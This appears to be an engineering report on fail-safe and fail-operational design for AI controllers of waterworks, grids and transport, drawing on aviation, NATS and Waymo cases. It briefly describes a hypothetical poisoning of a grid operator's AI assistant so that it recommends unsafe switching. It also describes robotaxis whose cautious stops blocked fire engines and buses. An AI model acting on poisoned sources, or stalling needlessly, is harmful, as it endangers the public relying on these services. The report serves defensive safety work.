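# Fail-safe and fail-operational design for essential services controlled by AI

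## What it means to fail safe or to keep working

Fail-safe and fail-operational design are two ways of preparing a machine for faults. When part of a fail-safe machine breaks, the machine stops and stays in a harmless state, while a fail-operational machine keeps doing its job. Both ideas are much older than AI, but anyone who lets an AI controller run part of a waterworks, a medicine supply chain or an electricity grid now has to choose between them. An AI controller here means a machine-learning system, possibly an agent built on a language model, whose outputs set or change how a physical service runs.

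A passenger train fails safe. In the usual air brake, pressure in a pipe along the whole train holds the brakes off, so if the pipe bursts or the air runs out, the brakes come on by themselves. Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, cited the British law behind this, the Regulation of Railways Act of 1889, which required self-applying brakes on every passenger train. The requirement still stands, and iTeh Standards' *EN 14198:2026* (2026), a catalogue summary of the current European standard for locomotive-hauled trains, lists automatic emergency braking for a train that separates.

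An aircraft landing itself in fog cannot stop safely just above the runway if something fails. Even breaking off the landing means it must keep flying, which requires working engines and controls. DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, therefore defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete the landing if any single component fails after the aircraft has passed a set point, such as the "alert height".

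### Faults, failures and safe states

Peacock remarked that the fail-safe quality of brakes "has never been precisely defined", and this was still a problem half a century later. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found many papers on cars that used terms such as "fail-safe" without defining them, and no definitions in the main car-safety standards. Their own definitions are exact enough to apply to a pumping station. However, they acknowledge that their work is mainly theoretical and that nobody had yet tried the definitions in the series production of a safety-critical system.

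A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, such as a cracked sensor or a corrupted file. A *failure* occurs when the part no longer does what its designers intended. A *safe state* is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and someone has to decide what level is unreasonable.

A safe state is a property of the physical process, not of the computer controlling it, a point Stolte and colleagues take from Hermann Kopetz's work on real-time systems. A control computer can shut down correctly while the chlorine pump it controls keeps running. Engineers also have to look beyond the individual machine to judge whether a state is safe. When a self-driving car pulls over and stops after a fault, the drivers behind it have to steer around it, and on a fast road the stationary car may itself pose a risk above the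 threshold.

Even for a train, the right response depends on where it is. Under the EU's rolling-stock rules (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025), a passenger alarm at a platform stops the train completely before the driver can cancel the braking. Elsewhere, the brakes come on about ten seconds after the alarm unless the driver acknowledges it, and the driver may override them at any time. A likely reason is that a train with a fire on board should avoid stopping in a tunnel.

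### Scoring a system

Stolte and colleagues turn these ideas into a short test. Let f stand for the set of faults present at one moment. The system's operability, o(f), takes one of three values:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function;
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide the function;
- o(f) = −1 in every other case.

Where o(f) = 1, a second comparison is between available performance, p_a(f), and nominal performance, p_nom. Available performance is what the system can still deliver with the faults f present, and nominal performance is what engineers expect of it with no faults. Performance here covers quantity, quality, timeliness and readiness.

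| Regime | Operability | Performance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 | p_a(f) ≥ p_nom | Full service continues safely |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 | p_a(f) < p_nom | Reduced service continues safely |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | none | The function ceases and the system moves to a defined safe state |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | not relevant | The system cannot hold a safe state |

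An imaginary waterworks must supply 100 million litres of clean water a day. If it still supplies 100 million after a fault, it is fail-operational for that fault. If it supplies only 60 million, but that is enough to keep people safe, it is fail-degraded. If it shuts its outlet while full reservoirs supply the town, it is fail-safe. If it sends out 100 million litres of badly treated water, it is fail-unsafe, even though the flow meter shows a normal reading. Nominal performance need not be the maximum, so a waterworks that can produce 130 million litres a day may lose 30 million and remain fail-operational.

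*Fail-silent* describes a faulty component that stops producing output instead of producing wrong output. Stolte and colleagues review the term but leave it out of their scheme. They argue that other authors do not distinguish it sharply from fail-safe, and that complete silence is hard to imagine because an output that suddenly stops also conveys information. The term is still useful for components, because a controller that stops sending commands is much easier to replace in time than one that keeps sending bad ones.

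Authors disagree about whether reduced service counts as fail-operational. Kopetz applies the term to systems that maintain a minimal level of service after a failure. Several automotive authors apply it to a car that preserves only its core functions, and only for long enough to reach a defined stopping condition. Others, including Stolte and colleagues, require full, normal operation to continue. This report follows them, using "fail-operational" for full service and "fail-degraded" for anything less. Because usage varies, a buyer who reads "fail-operational" in a supplier's offer cannot tell from the term alone how much service will continue after a failure, or for how long.

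### A label holds only for stated faults

Because the score depends on f, no system is fail-operational in general. A plant with 20 distinct possible faults has 2^20 combinations of them, a little over a million, which is too many to analyse. Car engineers often assume a single fault at a time, in which case their label doesn't cover two faults at once. Stolte and colleagues take the strict view that one uncovered combination, even within the assumed number of faults, invalidates a label attached to the whole system.

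In aviation, the same equipment can change category after a failure. Under *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), a landing system that loses its fail-operational capability after a first failure must from then on behave as a fail-passive one. If it fails again, it must disengage without seriously disturbing the aircraft's path.

A component can also fail safe while the whole system keeps working. Stolte and colleagues show this with an electronic steering system in which two motors, A and B, share the turning force. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism makes it go slack, so it applies no force. Motor A has stopped doing its job in a defined and harmless way, and its score is 0. The steering is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the full force the car needs, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive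 safely.

The reverse combination matters even more for AI. In the second example, the main software of a self-driving car can no longer keep the car safe, so its own score is −1. A separate emergency-stop system takes over and brings the car to rest, so the car as a whole scores 0. A system can therefore be safe even if its main controller is untrustworthy, but the selector, which decides whose commands reach the wheels, must itself be fail-operational. A plant that relies on switching from an AI controller to a simpler, well-understood baseline controller depends on its switch in the same way.

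The scheme fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that engineers have specified the system sufficiently and know its technological limits, and that faults are discrete and distinguishable. A machine-learning controller can give a harmful output even when every component works, because it has met a situation that its training data did not contain. The cause hardly matters to the person running the plant, and a harmful output counts as a fault here either way. But nobody can list such outputs in advance the way they can list sensors and cables, so a claim that an AI controller is covered for "all faults" deserves suspicion.

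### Where AI acts in a plant

Engineers commonly sort industrial control into levels using a scheme called the Purdue Model. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also used the model to organise *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance it wrote with eight partner agencies. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment.

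Level 0, the lowest, consists of the field devices, such as sensors, valves and pumps, which supply data for AI models. Level 1 holds the local controllers, mostly small rugged computers that keep a flow or a pressure at its target. Some newer ones run lightweight, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state. Level 2 is the supervisory system, where operators watch and direct a whole process and models check the equipment for early signs of trouble. Level 3 covers the site, including its maintenance plans and stored records. AI at this level predicts repairs and makes recommendations to operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where companies do their planning and analysis.

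According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant network. CISA's list includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where AI can be used but not how often it is. This division is also changing. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes language models and agents as increasingly present in the operations of energy, water and health infrastructure, with adoption running ahead of assurance. It also describes "shadow AI", unapproved tools that staff use for jobs such as troubleshooting or writing code. These tools influence the plant but don't appear on any diagram of it.

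How much authority the AI has matters as much as its level. It may only recommend actions for a person to take. It may change set-points, the target values that local controllers then hold by ordinary means. Or it may send commands directly to valves, breakers or pumps.

If an AI that adjusts set-points goes offline, the local controllers keep holding the last targets, which may be good enough for minutes or days, depending on how fast conditions change. A valve under an AI's direct control stops receiving commands, so the designer must decide beforehand what it will do in that case. CISA urges caution with AI systems that exercise direct control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises limiting such control where no human is in the loop.

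An AI that only recommends actions is often harmless compared with one that carries them out, but Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where it is not. A grid operator uses an assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network's layout. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The human operator, who is tired, short of time and surrounded by alarms, accepts it because it seems consistent with procedure. Each step in the scenario is ordinary. Once staff routinely follow the AI's advice, it is in effect a controller, and its loss or corruption needs the same planning as a controller's would.

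### How operators lose an AI controller

An operator can lose an AI controller in five ways, which differ most in whether anyone notices. The controller can stop sending outputs, send wrong ones, drift, or lose its data or network, or somebody can withdraw it.

The easiest failure to detect is an AI controller that stops sending commands, but the system still has to check for it. Because a set-point stays where the last command left it, a dead controller can look the same as one that has no change to make. The usual remedy is a watchdog timer, which IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* describes as forcing a processor to reset if its software stops responding within a defined interval. Late commands belong in the same category, since a command that arrives after its deadline is no better than none. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing that plant control requires.

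Wrong outputs are obvious only when they are absurd. Even a crude range check will catch an order to open a valve to 400 per cent, but it will miss a chemical dose that is a fifth too low. Language models make errors harder still to spot, because their false statements can be as fluent as their true ones. CISA concludes that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

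Drift is hard to notice because the model loses accuracy slowly as conditions move away from its training data, perhaps after a change in the plant's process, and each output looks much like the one before. Operators can detect it only by comparing the outputs with something outside the model. CISA suggests statistical checks for outliers, independent sensors, and staff who can still judge a machine by its heat or vibration. It also tells operators to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control. Such thresholds make a bad controller fail-silent in its effect on the plant, so a hidden failure becomes obvious. However, false alarms cause needless downtime and wear down the people who must respond to them.

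Data loss from a cut cable usually shows at once, but a frozen sensor that repeats its last good reading does not, and the AI controller will go on calculating from that reading. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and CISA advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. If it cannot, one outage at the supplier may disable the AI at many plants at once.

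Withdrawal is the deliberate removal of a working AI controller by its operator, its supplier or a government. It is the only one of the five that can be scheduled, but the party ordering the removal decides how much notice the plant gets.

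## How to decide whether stopping is safe

Stopping is safe when people can do without a service for longer than the operator needs to restore it. To find out, an engineer splits the service into functions. For each function, the engineer lists the harm that a wrong action or a missing action would do, and estimates how long users can manage without it and how long recovery will take. If recovery takes too long, the engineer must weigh the harm of an interruption against the risk of carrying on with a controller that nobody fully trusts.

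A service has to be split into functions before deciding whether stopping is safe, because the answer is rarely the same for the whole service. A waterworks can usually pause its intake from the river without anyone noticing, but a loss of pressure in the mains affects customers almost at once. A function is small enough to analyse when a single description of "stopped" fits all of it, such as "intake gate closed" or "dosing pump off". If one AI controller runs several functions, the engineer also has to consider what happens when they all stop together.

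### Wrong action against no action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before they cause accidents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies it to AI coding agents inside a company that develops them, but the method works equally well for a pumping station.

The analyst starts with the losses that nobody would accept, such as illness from tap water, and with the hazards, meaning conditions that lead to those losses when circumstances are bad. The next job is to draw the service as a set of controllers, which may be people, software or organisations. Each one sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The analyst then takes every control action in turn and asks when it would create a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, gives four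 possibilities. Here they are for an AI controller that can raise the chlorine dose at a waterworks:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | Germs survive in dirty river water |
| It acts when it should not | Customers receive too much chlorine |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dose rises after the dirty water has passed |
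| It stops too soon or continues too long | The dose drops while dirty water is still arriving |

The top row is the harm from taking no action, and the other rows are forms of wrong action. Switching the controller off prevents the wrong actions, but it guarantees the harm in the top row whenever the water needs a higher dose. The safety of switching off therefore depends on how severe that harm would be.

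Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA partly because methods that start from broken parts can miss hazards that arise from interactions between working parts. STPA therefore suits machine learning, where a controller can cause harm even when nothing is broken. They acknowledge that two analysts would plausibly produce different lists from the same material, so it is worth having a second team draw up its own list before anyone relies on the first.

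Boeing got this comparison wrong on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which on the Indonesian aircraft read 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

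MCAS would have done far less harm by doing nothing. It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling in an unusual part of its flight range, and pilots could fly without it. The crew who flew the Indonesian aircraft the day before the crash faced the same fault, switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, and landed safely. MCAS should therefore have stopped by default when a sensor reading was doubtful, even though the aircraft had to keep flying. The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 compares two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree.

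The timing of the stop mattered too. The Ethiopian pilots used the same cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was fast and badly out of trim, and they could not correct the trim by hand. In their analysis of AI agents, Carlucci and colleagues also found that delays in monitoring and intervention could make an otherwise valid control action ineffective.

### The buffer-time test

Once the list of harms is ready, the question becomes one of time. *Buffer time*, B, is how long users are protected by stock, storage or physical inertia after the function stops. *Recovery time*, R, is the time to detect the loss, hand over control and restart the function. Stopping is a safe default only if

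B > R + M,

where M is a safety margin. Recovery time is itself a sum:

R = time to detect + time to hand over + time to restart.

Both estimates should be pessimistic. The estimate of B should assume the busiest hour and the lowest stock that the operator normally allows. The estimate of R should come from a drill held at night or on a public holiday, timed from the loss of the function rather than from when staff began to respond. The margin has to cover whatever the drill left out.

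A failure in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023 provides unusually good figures for this test. NATS, the company that controls aircraft over the UK, used a main system and a backup to turn incoming flight plans into data for its controllers. According to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority appointed, a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris included the code DVL. That code stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it.

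The main system disconnected itself so that no corrupt data would reach controllers. The backup, running the same software, then received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both were disconnected within about 20 seconds. Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 an hour for the automatic system at a busy time.

The buffer was nominally four hours, because another system always held the data for flights due in that period. But the stored data started going stale at once, because flights change their route, speed and height. NATS published traffic restrictions a little over two hours after the failure. Its investigators found that staff had disagreed about what the four hours meant, and that some had expected restrictions only towards the end. The investigators also saw little benefit in a larger store, since it would mostly hold more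 stale data.

Automatic processing resumed after about six hours, which was longer than both the buffer's nominal four hours and the two hours that proved useful.

Reaching the right people took much of the recovery time. The engineer qualified to restart the whole system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Nobody called the software's supplier until 12:39, more than four hours into the failure. Engineers then isolated the troublesome plan within 19 minutes, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27. If somebody had called the supplier immediately and the work had taken just as long, recovery would have taken 1 hour 48 minutes, just inside the useful buffer. This estimate is optimistic because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called.

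NATS estimated that keeping this grade of engineer on site at all times to shorten recovery would cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that year-round cover might not be worth the cost, but saw a case for on-site cover in the busy summer months.

Stopping protected the aircraft. NATS found no flight safety events resulting from the failure, and about three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated. The software failed safe, and the airspace as a whole was fail-degraded. But the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

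The panel concluded that the system should have had a better way to handle the bad plan, such as quarantining it. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and that controllers need data on every aircraft. The panel was not persuaded, and its view seems right for most services, which suggests that a designer should look for something smaller to stop, such as one message, one batch or one pump, before stopping a function.

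Even a stop that passes the time test can cause damage while the system is shutting down. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of the particle accelerator at CERN, argues that safety depends on the path between two states as well as on the states themselves. For example, a pump that stops abruptly can send a pressure surge through its pipes. The stopping sequence therefore needs its own analysis, and the plan should include the time the sequence takes.

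### When the buffer is too short

If a function fails the test, stopping it will hurt somebody, so the operator has to compare that harm with the expected harm of continuing. Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI controller runs a pump that maintains water pressure in a hilltop district. If the pump stops, a small tank can supply customers for one hour, but a crew needs three hours to take over from the controller. An alarm suggests that the controller may be misreading a sensor. Stopping the pump immediately would leave the taps dry for two hours, which the engineers rate at 10 units of harm. A wrong command from the controller could burst a main, which they rate at 200 units.

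The controller has to run for only two hours, R − B, because the tank covers the third hour, while the crew finishes. A real plan would add the margin. If p is the probability of a burst main during those two hours, the expected harm of continuing is 200p, and the harm of stopping at once is 10.

| Probability of a burst main, p | Harm of continuing | Harm of stopping now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
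| 1% | 2 | 10 | Continue |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 20% | 40 | 10 | Stop |

The break-even probability is the harm of stopping divided by the harm of a wrong action, here 10/200, or 5%. Nobody can say exactly how likely an AI controller is to go wrong after a strange alarm, but the engineers don't need an exact value. They should stop unless they can give good reason to think the probability is well below 5%.

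The severity figures can be wrong too. Sakharov recounts how an electrical fault at CERN in 2008 released several tonnes of helium into the accelerator's tunnel, at a rate well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers can sensibly check a decision by multiplying the worst harm by ten and seeing whether the decision still holds. In the pump example, the break-even probability would fall to 0.5%, and an engineer who had accepted a 1% probability would now have to stop.

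Expected harm also treats a small chance of many deaths as equal to a larger chance of a few, which many people would reject. An operator can therefore set an upper limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, regardless of the expected harm. An operator who decides to continue can still narrow the range of commands that the AI may send, reduce output, or hand over to a baseline controller if the plant has one.

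### The cost of false stops

A *trip* is a mechanism that stops a function when a reading crosses a set limit. Making it more sensitive catches more real faults but also causes more unnecessary stops, each of which does some harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant's operators expect ten dangerous faults over the life of its controller. A missed fault causes 100 units of harm, and every stop, justified or not, causes 2.

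| Trip setting | Faults caught | Faults missed | False stops | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 × 100 + 13 × 2 = 226 |
| More sensitive | 9 | 1 | 105 | 1 × 100 + 114 × 2 = 328 |

The more sensitive trip catches one more fault but still does more harm overall. It would be the better choice if each stop did less than about 1 unit of harm, so it is suitable only for a function with a long buffer. The totals also leave out the risk that operators will start to override the sensitive trip, because 105 of its 114 stops are false. Comparing several channels before stopping can reduce false stops without missing as many faults as a less sensitive trip would.

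Stopping out of caution can cause problems of its own, as it did for Waymo's robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in the road.

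At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Video at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The worst claim, that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, comes second-hand from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The summary also reports that people had to remove about 60 cars by hand, so most of the stopped cars eventually moved on.

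For a single car on an ordinary day, pausing to ask is a reasonable default because an answer comes quickly. Recovery takes longer when many cars ask at once. In an invented example, remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute but 100 arrive, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some of them were also blocking each other, so clearing one could require moving another first.

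The same could happen to any group of plants that share an AI supplier or a support desk. An operator should therefore measure how long recovery takes when a common cause stops every unit, during the kind of emergency likely to do so. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

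Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Robotaxis still had problems in unusual conditions. In July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

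Waymo then had the opposite problem. In November 2026 California barred it from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. KTVU's headline, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), gives the state's reason. These incidents may be unrelated to the change after the power cut, but they are a reminder that a company can't fix unnecessary stops just by making its cars less likely to stop. A dark junction and a freeway construction zone need separate defaults, because the harms from wrong action and no action are different in each.

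### Does continuing just protect revenue?

An operator usually earns money while its service runs, so a rule that sometimes lets a doubtful controller keep running may look like an excuse to put revenue before safety. The history of the 737 MAX lends some support to this objection, since a US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's programme under great financial pressure.

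But operators do not always have a financial incentive to keep a service running. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets in 2023, roughly 2% of the estimated total cost of the failure. Airlines and passengers paid most of the rest. A robotaxi company is in a similar position when its car stops at a junction. The company avoids a possible collision, for which it might have to pay, while the people stuck behind the car are delayed. An operator that doesn't pay for interruptions may stop too readily and spend too little on recovery.

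Regulators can give operators a financial reason to avoid interruptions by charging for them. The CAA's panel noted that companies owning the cables from British offshore wind farms can lose up to half a year's revenue for a serious outage, with the loss spread over as much as five years. NATS objected that large liabilities might discourage it from restricting air traffic when safety required it. The panel disagreed, because the law, NATS's licence and its culture all put safety first. NATS's worry deserves more weight for a plant run by a new AI operator, which might not have such strong protections.

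The objection still raises a real concern about who decides, and when. A manager facing an alarm and a production target will be tempted to believe that the controller is probably fine. The operator should therefore set its thresholds before any alarm, and the comparison should count harm to the public but not lost revenue. If a function passes the buffer-time test, it stops, without debate about p. Someone who is not responsible for output also needs the authority to stop the function. When Carlucci and colleagues pieced together a typical AI developer's safety arrangements from public documents, they could identify who was allowed to expand an AI system's use, but not who was allowed to cut it back.

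## Keeping control through faults with redundant controllers

When a function fails the buffer-time test, it must keep running through a fault. The usual method is redundancy: several controllers, or *channels*, do the same job so that the others can carry on when one goes wrong. This works very well against faults that affect one channel at a time, but does little against a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several channels at once. AI models that seem separate may share many such causes.

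### How an aircraft lands itself after a fault

Automatic landing systems come in two main grades, fail-operational and *fail-passive*. When a fail-passive system disconnects after a fault, the pilots normally abandon the landing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets visibility requirements for each grade. Its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) requires visibility of at least 600 feet (175 metres) in the touchdown area for a fail-passive landing. The pilots must also confirm by eye, usually no lower than 50 feet above the runway, that the aircraft will land in the right place. If the systems for landing and for steering along the runway are both fail-operational, the minimum visibility falls to 300 feet (75 metres), and the pilots need not see the runway before touchdown. An AI controller that disconnects itself and hands the plant to an operator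 is fail-passive, so its safety depends on the operator's ability to see what is happening and take over at once.

A fail-operational landing also has an *alert height*, normally between 50 and 200 feet above the runway. If a redundant part fails above that height, the pilots must abandon the approach, but if it fails below, the aircraft can land on the remaining parts. At a typical descent rate of about 12 feet a second, the last 200 feet take around 17 seconds, so the aircraft relies on those parts only briefly. For a landing after a malfunction to count as safe, the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* requires the aircraft to touch down between 200 and 3,000 feet past the start of the runway, with its outer wheels within 70 feet of the centre line. A waterworks could define "full service" just as precisely by giving ranges for pressure and chlorine.

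But a waterworks runs all year, so the two remaining channels must keep working until somebody repairs the failed one. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 hours on average. If a repair takes a day, the chance that one of the two remaining channels fails first is about 5%. If it takes an hour, the chance is about 0.2%. The alert height is still a useful idea for short, risky operations such as restarting a treatment line. Staff can check that every channel works before they begin, and postpone the job if one doesn't.

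### Nine lanes and three modes

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how to move the control surfaces. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) explains that fly-by-wire typically has to survive two failures because the aircraft needs it for the whole flight, while automatic landing typically has to survive one.

The Boeing 777 has three such computers. According to Bartley's *Boeing B-777* (2001), each contains three *lanes* that do the same calculations. The lanes within a computer compare their outputs, and if one is wrong, the other two exclude it. The three computers then compare their commands, and each passes on the middle value. This *mid-value selection* removes a single wild command, too high or too low. Each computer makes its own selection, so no single voting device can bring down the whole system.

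The computers treat their sensors similarly, taking the middle reading of three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If one altimeter has failed and the other two then disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings, because nothing shows which is right.

Airlines may fly the 777 indefinitely with one of its nine lanes broken, according to FlightGlobal. Bartley gives limits of ten days with two lanes out in different computers and one day with a whole computer out.

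FlightGlobal reports that each computer's three lanes use different microprocessors, so a design error in one type of chip should not stop them all. Bartley calls the lanes identical, probably because they do the same calculations.

If too much equipment fails, the 777 falls back in steps. In Normal mode, the pilots have every feature, including extra resistance in the control wheel when they bank too steeply. If the computers lose essential inputs, such as all airspeed data, they switch automatically to Secondary mode, which lacks those protections but still lets the pilots fly for a long time. In Direct mode, simpler, mainly analogue electronics replace the flight computers and move the surfaces as the pilot moves the controls. Steel cables still work two wing panels and the tail trim. Each step gives up some performance but depends on fewer working parts, which is also why a plant has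 a baseline controller.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known safety target is that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. System faults caused roughly a tenth of accidents, or about four in every 10 million flight hours, and the target was to bring this below one. On the assumption that a large aircraft has 100 possible system failures that could each kill people, each could have a hundredth of the total:

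10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The billion-hour figure therefore applies to a single type of failure, such as the loss of all the flight computers. The allowance for all the aircraft's systems together is 100 times larger. The billion-hour figure is also an average, which the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* calculates by dividing the predicted number of failures, over the working life of every aircraft of a type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

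Nobody can test software to this standard, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods could not establish such reliability for a single program or for several programs working together. The FAA instead relies on *development assurance* to address design errors. This is a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. A supplier who cites testing as evidence that an AI controller fails only once in a billion hours is making a claim that the aviation industry does not make about its own software.

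### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each channel has a probability p = 0.001 of failing during a mission, which could be a flight or a week of pumping. With two-out-of-three voting, the system follows any two channels that agree, and it fails if at least two channels fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003.

That is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than a single channel.

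Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables all three. Engineers often write this share as β (beta), so here β = 0.1, and

P ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² = 0.0001 + 0.0000024 ≈ 0.0001.

The system now fails in about 1 mission in 10,000, so three channels are only ten times better than one. Adding more channels barely helps, because five independent channels with a three-out-of-five vote would fail in about 1 mission in 100 million, but the common cause keeps the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. In the three-channel system, β would have to be below about 3p, or 0.3%, for common causes to matter less than coinciding independent failures. An operator with money for a fourth channel would usually do better to spend it on making the first three less alike.

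Voting can also decide when to stop a function. Suppose that several channels watch for danger, and that each has a 0.001 probability of missing a real fault and a 0.001 probability of raising a false alarm during a normal mission. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can order a stop. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both must agree. With independent errors, the results are:

| Channels needed to order a stop | Missed faults per million real faults | False stops per million normal missions |
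|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One out of two | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Two out of two | about 2,000 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 3 |

One-out-of-two suits a function with a long buffer, where a false stop does little harm. Two-out-of-two makes sense only where a false stop does more harm than a missed fault. Two-out-of-three handles both false stops and missed faults well but needs a third channel. If a tenth of the errors had a common cause, each single-digit figure in the table would rise to about 100.

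A pair of controllers can also check each other. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Stopping was acceptable in both cases because the A310's crew had backup procedures and a train can wait at a red light. A disagreement between two controllers doesn't reveal which one is at fault, so a function that must continue needs a third channel or a fallback.

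### When separate programs make the same mistake

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

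Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 inputs with joint failures, a tenth as many.

The published counts can also be used to estimate the benefit of voting. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. In a group of three picked at random, at least two programs would have failed on the same input about 37 times, compared with about once if failures had been independent. Voting would still have been worthwhile, since it made failures about 19 times rarer, but with independent failures it would have made them more than 600 times rarer. The formula above gives roughly the same 19-fold improvement when β is 5%.

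The programmers made mistakes in the same parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everybody. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes.

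The programs were short, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside university, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that voting was useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

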